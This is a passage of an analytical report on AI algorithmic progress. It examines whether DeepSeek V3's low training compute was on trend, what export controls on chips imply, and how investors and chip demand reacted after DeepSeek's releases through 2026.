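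Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which most estimates largely miss. Its author admits that the guess might change from one day to the next.

Other recent estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a factor of 3.2 a year from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 and measured a factor of 1.57.

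| Source | Yearly factor | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | 4 | None given | A guess for early 2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | All training |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | Running finished models |
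| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Pretraining of very small models |

Policy documents also give different estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, citing only a 2024 study.

One reason for the spread is that companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to compare. Short intervals between models can also distort the estimates. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this fivefold reduction as one month of progress gives a yearly factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, but the reduction reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies.

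*Algorithmic progress in language models* avoids this problem by assuming that all labs are equally efficient at any given time, which is also false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

### Amodei's eightfold saving

Amodei argued that V3 could have cost eight times less to train than the American models of a year earlier and still have been on trend. He multiplied two factors:

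expected saving = 4 for a year of progress × 2 for lower quality = 8

The 4 is the saving on a model of equal quality. The 2 reflects Amodei's judgement that V3 was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by about as much as halving the compute would make a model worse. A model can be cheap because its methods are better or because it is less capable, and Amodei wanted to give DeepSeek credit only for better methods.

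A full year is a little too long, since Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that time, a fourfold yearly rate gives a 2.2- to 3.2-fold saving, and the allowance for quality raises it to between 4.5- and 6.3-fold. The actual saving was perhaps four- to ninefold. That puts V3 roughly on trend, as Amodei said, though "on-trend at best" is too strong.

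This result depends heavily on the factor of 2. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend predicts only a 2.2- to 3.2-fold saving, and DeepSeek beat the trend. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests and called his allowance "quite generous" to V3. Public benchmarks suggest that V3 was the better model.

Amodei also compared prices. Anthropic charged about ten times less for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than OpenAI had charged 15 months earlier for the original GPT-4, and Sonnet was the better model. This shows that large price drops were not new. But a company can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, so the comparison is weak evidence about training costs.

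### V3 against three earlier models

Comparing compute avoids the uncertainty about prices. Epoch AI's data on AI models lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and gives estimates for three obvious comparison models. The expected saving in the table below is the yearly factor raised to the number of years elapsed. For GPT-4 that is 3^1.8 to 4^1.8, or about 7 to 12.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
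|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Confidence in that figure | Likely | Confident | **Speculative** |
| Months until V3's release | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Compute as a multiple of V3's | 6.2 | 11 | 7.9 |
| Expected saving at 3 to 4 times a year | 7.1–12 | 1.6–1.8 | 1.8–2.1 |
| V3's lead on Epoch AI's capability index | 10.8 points | 8.7 points | 6.5 points |
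| Saving after allowing for that lead | About 100 | About 110 | About 40 |

Without any adjustment for capability, whether V3's saving beat the trend depends entirely on which model it is compared with. Compared with GPT-4, V3 saved slightly less than the trend predicts. Compared with Sonnet, it saved about four times more than predicted, and compared with Llama, six or seven times more.

The estimated saving is larger after adjusting for capability, because V3 scores 10.8 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The index is a rescaled version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Their central estimate implies that ten times more compute adds 0.39 units to the original scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and about 24 points apart on the index, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth roughly 9 index points. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 16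 times more compute to match V3's lead over GPT-4 with its 2023 methods. Multiplying this by the 6.2 in the table gives a saving of about 100 times.

V3's saving of about 100 times is far more than a yearly factor of 3 or 4 predicts, but those factors mostly come from other measures of performance. Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year predicts a saving of about 60 times since GPT-4, which is close to 100 given how rough both numbers are. V3's saving could be from about 60 to 300 times if the value of extra compute is as high or as low as in the individual Llama generations. It would be only about 10 times, within the range predicted by 3 to 4 times a year, if V3's true index score is at the bottom of its 95% interval and GPT-4's is at the top.

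The index probably overstates V3's performance for its cost. Epoch AI gives one score to both the December 2024 version and an improved March 2025 version, but the cost figure is for the December version. DeepSeek also used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. Ho and colleagues left models trained by distillation out of their main analysis because the compute for a final training run doesn't include the compute used for the teacher.

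Microsoft's Phi-4, released two weeks before V3, shows how much such training can affect the result. Phi-4 used 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of V3's compute, and scored 5.8 points lower. The difference in compute alone would account for 5 of those points. On this measure, V3 was hardly more efficient than an American model from the same month, so its apparent saving was not unique. The comparison does not establish that Microsoft and DeepSeek were equally good at training large models, because the Phi models are well known for training on synthetic data (text written by other AI models) and Phi-4's index score is quite uncertain.

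The comparison with Sonnet has a different weakness, which is that Sonnet's compute had to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates compute from test scores when a developer discloses too little. It uses models whose compute is known to find how scores rise with compute, then calculates how much compute would match the other model's scores. This gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet, a third more than the figure in the table.

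That method assumes that Sonnet was about as efficient as other models of its time. If Anthropic had better methods than most, Sonnet needed less compute than estimated, and V3's saving was smaller. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was on V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, where the method overestimated compute by a factor of 4.6, presumably because V2 was unusually efficient. If the Sonnet estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, Sonnet used between 5 and 23 times as much compute as V3.

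The estimate depends just as much on how quality is judged. V3's saving over Sonnet is a factor of about 4 (7.9 ÷ 2) with Amodei's allowance and about 40 with the index. Comparing the same two models can therefore put V3 either close to the trend or far above it.

Llama 3.1 405B has the most reliable compute figure, because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training text. But Llama was already behind the trend. Meta trained it 16 months after GPT-4 came out, on 1.8 times as much compute, and it scored 2 points higher. The extra compute alone would have added about 2.3 points, so by this rough measure Meta's methods in mid-2024 were no more efficient than OpenAI's in early 2023. The efficiency gap between V3 and Llama therefore reflects almost two years of progress, although the models came out five months apart. If progress is counted from GPT-4's release, comparing V3 with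 Llama gives almost the same answer as comparing it with GPT-4.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Llama in its argument about export controls. Llama was the best American model with well-documented training, but the leading American labs did not publish how they trained their models. Epoch AI guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek was still about six months behind those labs in software efficiency. V3 may have looked exceptional partly because the training details of its most efficient competitors were secret.

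Meta made a similar jump in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. It took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a seventeenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and scored 5 points higher on the index. Amodei had predicted that American companies would soon achieve the same savings without copying DeepSeek, but the compute figures don't show whether Meta did so independently.

These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek was ahead of Meta and probably at least on trend, but they can't show that V3 was a break from the past. They support the first half of the compute reading, that the saving was a fairly normal step, and support the efficiency reading less than a comparison with Llama alone would. The imitation reading gains a little support because part of V3's efficiency may have come from distilling other models' outputs.

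### Better data as a source of efficiency

If methods improved tenfold every year, the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and V3 would have brought a millionfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch suggests that developers either gained much of their efficiency from better training data or adopted a few methods whose benefits grew as they used more compute.

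Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, although he names V3's attention method among the larger recent changes in model design. Patel and Han tested this idea by combining public text collections from different years with a 2019 recipe based on GPT-2, a 2025 recipe based on the open model OLMo-2, and several recipes in between. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model design a factor of 3.7.

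Model design may still matter a lot in large training runs. Patel and Han point out that many design improvements exist to keep very large runs from failing, so they bring little benefit in small ones. They also expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which can absorb more data of mixed quality. V3 took more than 300,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, so their 12-to-3.7 split can't be applied to it.

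Because V3's training data is secret, nobody outside DeepSeek can work out how much of the saving came from the data. If much of it came from using text written by stronger models, the saving depended indirectly on chips, because someone first had to train those models. This effect can be large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an older language model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed.

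### Gains that grow with scale

The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies.

They first trained a small modern language model, then replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the change to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so some of the gains overlapped.

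Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts raises the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is still almost 300 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer saved more compute at larger scales. They compared it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate a factor of about 77 at the compute of typical notable models in 2017.

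For typical notable models of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate the total gain as follows:

352 from early Transformers × 3.7 from a better balance of model size and data × 2.6 from everything else ≈ 3,400

The first two factors grow with compute and make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The total works out to a factor of about 2.1 a year and leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained.

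A developer that never used more than 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from the same inventions, less than it gained from better hardware. Suppose a published method cuts compute needs by a factor of 2 for one lab and by a factor of 3 for a lab with ten times the chips. The larger lab's advantage in effective compute then grows from 10-fold to 15-fold. Amodei's argument assumed only that everyone gains equally from a new method, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest developers gain the most.

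The paper's evidence for this is indirect. The largest Transformers in its scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected that an earlier version extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Training V3 took 250 times as much compute as the 2023 level the paper extrapolated to. The researchers did not run their own tests of data, mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning. They also had little earlier research on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap with Transformers.

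The paper also shows that the speed of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Consider a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, with nothing new invented after the first model. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, because the models keep getting larger. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of 2, the paper's estimate for mixtures of experts, so its growth would be 0% a year.

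V3's saving is ambiguous in the same way. A lab that already used mixtures of experts in 2024 would have gained much less from DeepSeek's methods than Meta, which had trained Llama 3.1 as an ordinary Transformer. A trend measured from an old model can also continue for years without making anyone's current model cheaper.

### Methods that pay off only in large models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to separate methods that help models of any size, which they call compute-independent, from those that mainly help large models, which they call compute-dependent. They trained models at two scales with nanoGPT, a simple program for training small language models, and compared versions with and without particular methods.

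The compute-independent methods together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and did about as well as the standard methods in the larger ones. This fits the idea that they start to help at larger scales, but even the larger models were too small to show a benefit.

Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture of experts, the method that most reduces V3's arithmetic, as compute-dependent. Choosing experts takes extra work, small models have too little capacity for the experts to specialize, and a large model needs many connected chips to hold all its experts. The researchers say the main benefits appear in models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP.

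Reaching that threshold of 10²³ FLOP would take about 81,000 chip-hours at the speed of V3's pretraining, or about $160,000 at $2 an hour. This would exclude many university groups but hardly any serious AI company. The classification is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's success on a few thousand chips. It would favour American companies only if the method's advantage kept growing well beyond V3's size, and the nanoGPT experiments can't show whether it does.

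How much the method saves is also unclear. Sanderson and colleagues calculate a factor of about 11 from the chip-hours for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but warn that the two models used different chips and differed in other ways. They consider the factor of 7 from a Google experiment more reliable. That experiment compared a mixture of experts with an ordinary model that used the same amount of arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2, based on other studies. If 2 is right, most of V3's saving came from something else.

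Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits may slow progress without stopping it. This supports only the weak form of the efficiency reading, because they also think many of the largest advances in capability depend on compute.

### What it takes to invent a method

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, asked how much compute researchers had used to develop new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the original paper, added up the compute for its experiments and noted the power of the chips.

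About half of the innovations needed no more total compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half, not necessarily the same ones, needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The inventors of the Transformer, for instance, used a single machine with eight chips, each far weaker than an H100. A quarter of the innovations required almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips at once, because researchers can't test a way to coordinate a large cluster without having one.

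Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries in inventing better methods. This is the best evidence here for the efficiency reading. Eight H100s fit in one server, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

Barnett could count only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out most failed attempts. He also left out later work that tested a method in larger models, and innovations that American labs kept secret. But he notes that researchers with few chips would probably have used them more carefully, so some of the innovations above the limits might have been possible anyway. The study covers only pretraining, so it does not apply to the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

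Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the computing power of the hardware by about 2.1. The computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett's list also partly supports the imitation reading. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations he attributes to V3, and he thinks even that share is probably too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. V3 therefore drew mostly on methods that others had published.

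### Inventing, testing and using a method

Gundlach and colleagues argue that efficiency gains need growing amounts of compute, while Barnett finds that researchers invented many of the methods on a handful of chips. Both can be right because they studied different steps. A lab has to think of a method, test whether it works in a large model, and then train a model large enough to benefit from it. Barnett mostly measured the compute used in the first step, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains in the last.

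Inventing the Transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 80,000 times less than DeepSeek later used to pretrain V3. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at a small scale would have missed most of the Transformer's benefit.

Testing a method on a large model can take far more compute than inventing it. DeepSeek's comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit training probably took around 220,000 chip-hours, or more than three years on eight chips. DeepSeek had good reason to run such a test before risking all of V3's training on a new number format. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

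A lab that can run only small experiments might also reject methods that would help large models. In the nanoGPT experiments, methods that Sanderson and colleagues expected to help large models made small ones worse. Barnett's list cannot include methods that researchers abandoned for this reason, so it probably understates how much a shortage of chips holds back discovery.

A follower that reads the published results can skip much of the work of inventing and testing methods, but it still needs enough chips to train a large model of its own. The imitation reading is therefore most convincing about what it takes to develop the methods, and the compute reading about what it takes to benefit from them.

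Export controls do little to stop a Chinese researcher with a good idea and one server, but they make it harder to test many ideas in large models, and harder still to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. In early 2025, DeepSeek had enough chips to do all three at the scale of V3, so its success could not show what would happen to a lab working at a much smaller scale than its competitors.

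The first step may also come to need more compute. If the trends Barnett measured continue until 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and those that require real training will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek could test a few ideas at that scale, but a company with ten times as many chips could test ten times as many.

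## Whether cheaper AI reduces the demand for chips

A lab with a more efficient method can train the same model on fewer chips. If every lab did so and changed nothing else, Nvidia would sell fewer chips. Many investors seem to have reasoned this way on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%. The company lost $592.7 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record for a Wall Street stock, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) puts the loss at $589 billion.

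### Who lost money on 27 January

The table shows how some other companies' shares moved that day. The figures for Amazon and Meta come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. The rest come from the Reuters report.

| Company | Role in AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equips data centres | −29.9% |
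| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Sells electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Sells chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Sells chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Runs data centres | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Buys and designs chips, sells AI | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells AI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Buys and designs chips, sells AI | +0.2% |
| Meta | Buys chips, develops AI | +1.9% |

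Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek could mean less demand for chips, fewer new power plants and less need for large data centres. The market losses fit that worry, since shares in the companies that supply AI developers fell hardest, while those of some of the biggest chip buyers rose a little. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 mainly as news about how much compute AI requires. A general fear of Chinese competition should also have hurt Meta, which had open-weight models of its own.

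The fall also reversed a rally from the previous Wednesday, when AI shares rose after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Oracle was one of its backers.

### The Jevons paradox

The number of chips the world needs depends on how much AI people use and on how many chips each use takes. Investors who sold Nvidia shares focused on the number of chips per use. The same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient, according to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025).

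The English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after engineers made steam engines more efficient. Each unit of power took less coal, so steam power became cheaper and people found many more uses for it. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) quotes his 1865 remark that it is "a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption.

Nadella had a stake in the question, since Microsoft was due to report its quarterly results two days later and Fortune (2025) expected investors to ask what DeepSeek meant for the company's spending on AI. But people with less at stake said similar things. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, told clients that cheaper AI would probably mean more AI, although he also thought DeepSeek had raised doubts about the idea that bigger is better. Analysts at Bank of America expected companies to adopt AI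 faster.

Whether the paradox holds depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If use varies as price to the power −e, then

spending = price × use, which varies as price^(1 − e)

A price cut reduces total spending when e, the price elasticity of demand, is below 1, and increases it when e is above 1. If the price of AI falls to a tenth of its previous level and e is 0.7, use grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, and spending falls by half. If e is 1.3, use grows by a factor of about 20 and spending doubles.

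The effect on chips also depends on why the price fell.

| | e = 0.7 | e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 5 times as much | 20 times as much |
| Total spending on AI | Half | Double |
| Chips needed, if each chip now does ten times the work | Half | Double |
| Chips needed, if sellers only cut their profit margins | 5 times as many | 20 times as many |

The last row matters because Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to profit margins. To the extent that Epoch was right, R1's low price was a reason to expect higher demand for chips even with an elasticity below 1. That price was bad news for companies that sold access to models at a high margin, which is a different worry from the one that drove down Nvidia's share price.

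Reasoning models can need more compute per answer even when each token takes less, because they generate so many tokens. If each token takes a tenth of the compute but an answer has 20 times as many tokens, the answer takes twice as much compute as before.

### How strongly users respond to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to estimate the elasticity from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model there at different prices. The researchers compared daily changes in each company's price with changes in its traffic, and found elasticities just above 1. If the true figure were 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by only about 26%.

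Even that is probably too high for AI as a whole. When one company cuts its price, some of its new traffic comes from competitors that serve the same model, which doesn't add to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore see "limited scope" for a Jevons effect, at least in the short run.

Such switching can be seen more clearly in OpenAI's large discounts on two of its models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and that of Luna 13.8-fold. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other labs.

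Neither piece of evidence captures a slow response like the one seen with coal, which took decades. A company won't redesign its products around a discount that lasts less than three weeks, but it might if it expects AI to stay cheap. The long-run elasticity of demand could then be well above the short-run one. Nobody has measured the long-run elasticity yet, and the autumn 2025 estimates can't rule out a much higher value.

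Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of the abilities that the best models had in 2023 fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones, a shift that a fixed elasticity leaves out. Amodei had similarly said that developers would put savings in training toward better models.

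### What investors learned that Monday

Share prices should move on new information, but when Nvidia's fell on 27 January, the cost of V3's final training run had been public for a month, the preview of R1 had been out for two months, and R1 itself had been available to download for a week. Amodei called the fall "baffling" and thought the release was clearly not bad for Nvidia.

The main change was that DeepSeek was getting more attention. Its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store that weekend. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how posts about AI spread on the social network, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January for this reason. Investors could learn nothing about the cost of training from the app's success. If anything, millions of people rushing to use a free reasoning model suggested that demand was very sensitive to price.

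A 12,000-word blog post also played a part. Jeffrey Emanuel published it on 24 January, arguing that investors should bet against Nvidia for several reasons, only one of which was DeepSeek. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* reports that 35 people read the post the next day, before two well-known technology investors shared it with their combined following of more than four million. Some investors may have sold because of Emanuel's other arguments, or because they expected everyone else to sell.

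A more charitable explanation for the delay is that investors were waiting for outsiders to assess the model. Most investors can't judge a technical report, and in December the only source for V3's cost was DeepSeek itself. Taboga notes that prices moved after outside analyses of R1 had begun to circulate. Waiting a week for engineers to try the model is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why those analyses should have led investors to expect lower chip sales.

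The size of the fall is also easy to misread. It does not mean that investors expected Nvidia to sell 17% fewer chips. The shares traded at about 56 times the company's yearly earnings, so most of their value depended on profits many years away. A crude textbook formula shows how sensitive such a price is:

price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate of profit)

If investors require a return of 10% a year, a ratio of 56 implies that they expect profits to grow by about 8.2% a year forever. A 17% fall brings the ratio to about 46.5, which implies growth of 7.8%. No analyst would assume constant growth for Nvidia, but the example shows that a small change in expectations about the distant future can reduce the company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors might change their expectations about the number of chips sold, the profit on each one or Nvidia's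 competitors.

### What the event studies measured

An event study compares how shares moved around an event with how they would normally have moved, given how the rest of the market moved. The difference, added up over several days, is the cumulative abnormal return. In the preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) applied this method to the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

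Zhao was mainly interested in companies that use AI, and sorted American companies by how often their managers had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024.

Those above the median gained 1.2% relative to the others, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. They were also more likely to tell investors later that they had adopted or would adopt open models such as DeepSeek's. Zhao found no significant effect in two checks where none should appear, one using the days before the release and one sorting companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs.

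AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6% over six days. This is limited evidence about chips because the group combines Nvidia with Meta and Amazon, which buy chips, and with the whole computer and electronics industries. The period also includes the Stargate rally, which may have hidden part of the fall. *Silicon Disruption*, a 2025 event study of American chip companies alone, likewise found a significant negative reaction.

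These results make it likely that investors expected cheap open models to help users of AI at the expense of its suppliers, but they can't show that investors were right. The people who traded on 27 January had no evidence about DeepSeek's methods beyond what the company and outside analysts had published. Nvidia's share price therefore adds almost no evidence about the efficiency reading for someone who has read the technical reports.

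### Chip sales after R1

Nvidia recovered some of the loss within days. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) reported that the company's market value was back above $3 trillion by Thursday. Nvidia's sales are better evidence of demand than its share price, because they record what customers bought. According to Taboga, its revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Such purchases are a major part of the large cloud companies' capital spending, the money they invest in buildings and equipment.

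Use grew as well. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold. These figures overstate the growth of AI use as a whole, because some of the increase came from OpenRouter gaining customers.

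The rise in chip sales doesn't establish what Taboga calls the "Jevons paradox in practice", because the paradox requires efficiency itself to have caused the increase, and the models also became much better. If e is 0.7, a tenfold price cut on its own would halve spending. But if better models also lead people to want four times as much AI at any given price, spending would double overall. Someone who saw only the doubling might conclude that e was above 1. To separate the two effects, one would have to know how many chips Nvidia would have sold if the models had improved but not become cheaper.

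The fear in January 2025 that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips did not come true in the following 15 months. The sell-off could still have been rational. If investors had seen a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half what they had thought, a fall of about 17% would have been correct, even though there would have been a two-in-three chance that the shares would later look underpriced.

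### How investors reacted to later releases

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, on 24 April 2026. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% that day, which took the company's value above $5 trillion, according to Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*. By the reasoning of January 2025, V4 should have hurt Nvidia more than R1 did, because V4's larger version needed 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor with very long texts, and DeepSeek had adapted it to Huawei chips.

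The rise suggests that investors no longer saw an efficient Chinese model as a threat to chip sales, but it was only one day's movement. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same day. Investors had also waited a long time for V4, so the price may already have reflected their expectations.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a better comparison because Taboga examined it in the same way as R1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times. But Nvidia lost only 4.6% around K3's release, while two Chinese AI labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. K3 was not especially cheap, and Taboga thinks investors saw it as a new competitor at existing prices. Investors' reasoning is therefore easier to infer from which companies gained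 or lost than from the size of the overall fall. However, K3's release overlapped with a broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the release's effect.

### What rising spending can show

The increase in chip sales counts against President Trump's prediction that companies would spend less and get the same result. It counts only weakly against the efficiency reading as a whole, since several of its supporters expected cheaper AI to increase total use. Nvidia's revenue includes both chips for training and chips for inference (running finished models for users), so sales would look the same whether training had become cheap and inference had grown enormously or labs were training ever larger models.

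The spending also doesn't prove that chips decide who leads. Companies that believe this will buy chips whether or not it is true, and each may be afraid to stop while its competitors continue. Rising spending fits the imitation reading too, because a leader whose results others copy within months might spend more to stay ahead.

Some of the investment may also turn out to be excessive. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Nvidia's sales in a single quarter were about five times the mid-year figure. Buyers were investing far ahead of this source of income, although the comparison leaves out consumer subscriptions and the AI that companies such as Google and Meta run in their own products.

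Idle chips and falling rental prices would be signs of overinvestment, while queues for access would point to real demand. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it couldn't serve them all. This is direct evidence of unmet demand for inference, but Moonshot is based in China, where American rules restrict the supply of chips, so we can infer little from it about whether American cloud companies have bought too many.

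## Whether limits on chips held DeepSeek back after R1

DeepSeek trained R1 when the H800 was still close to the best chip in wide use. After R1, American companies bought far more chips, and DeepSeek could not legally buy the best ones. Its later models are therefore a better test of the three readings than R1 is.

### The missing successor

DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August, but no R2. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had put off R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training after having trouble with the Ascend chips' quality, the slow links between them, and Huawei's immature software.

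DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it was comparable on reasoning tests to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. The company acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attributed this to "fewer total training FLOPs", and planned to use more compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a quarter more than V3 a year earlier.

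DeepSeek seems to have lost ground in the year after R1. On Epoch AI's capability index, R1 was 1.7 points behind o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1. V3.2 was 9.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out two weeks before V3.2. If a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points, the gap grew from about a 1.5-fold difference in compute to an 11-fold one. Both estimates are rough, especially the first, because R1's score is uncertain by about two points either way.

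### What V4 gained from more compute

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. The table compares their base models with V3.2's, using scores from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. The compute figures for V4 are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb for pretraining.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
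| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Recall of obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

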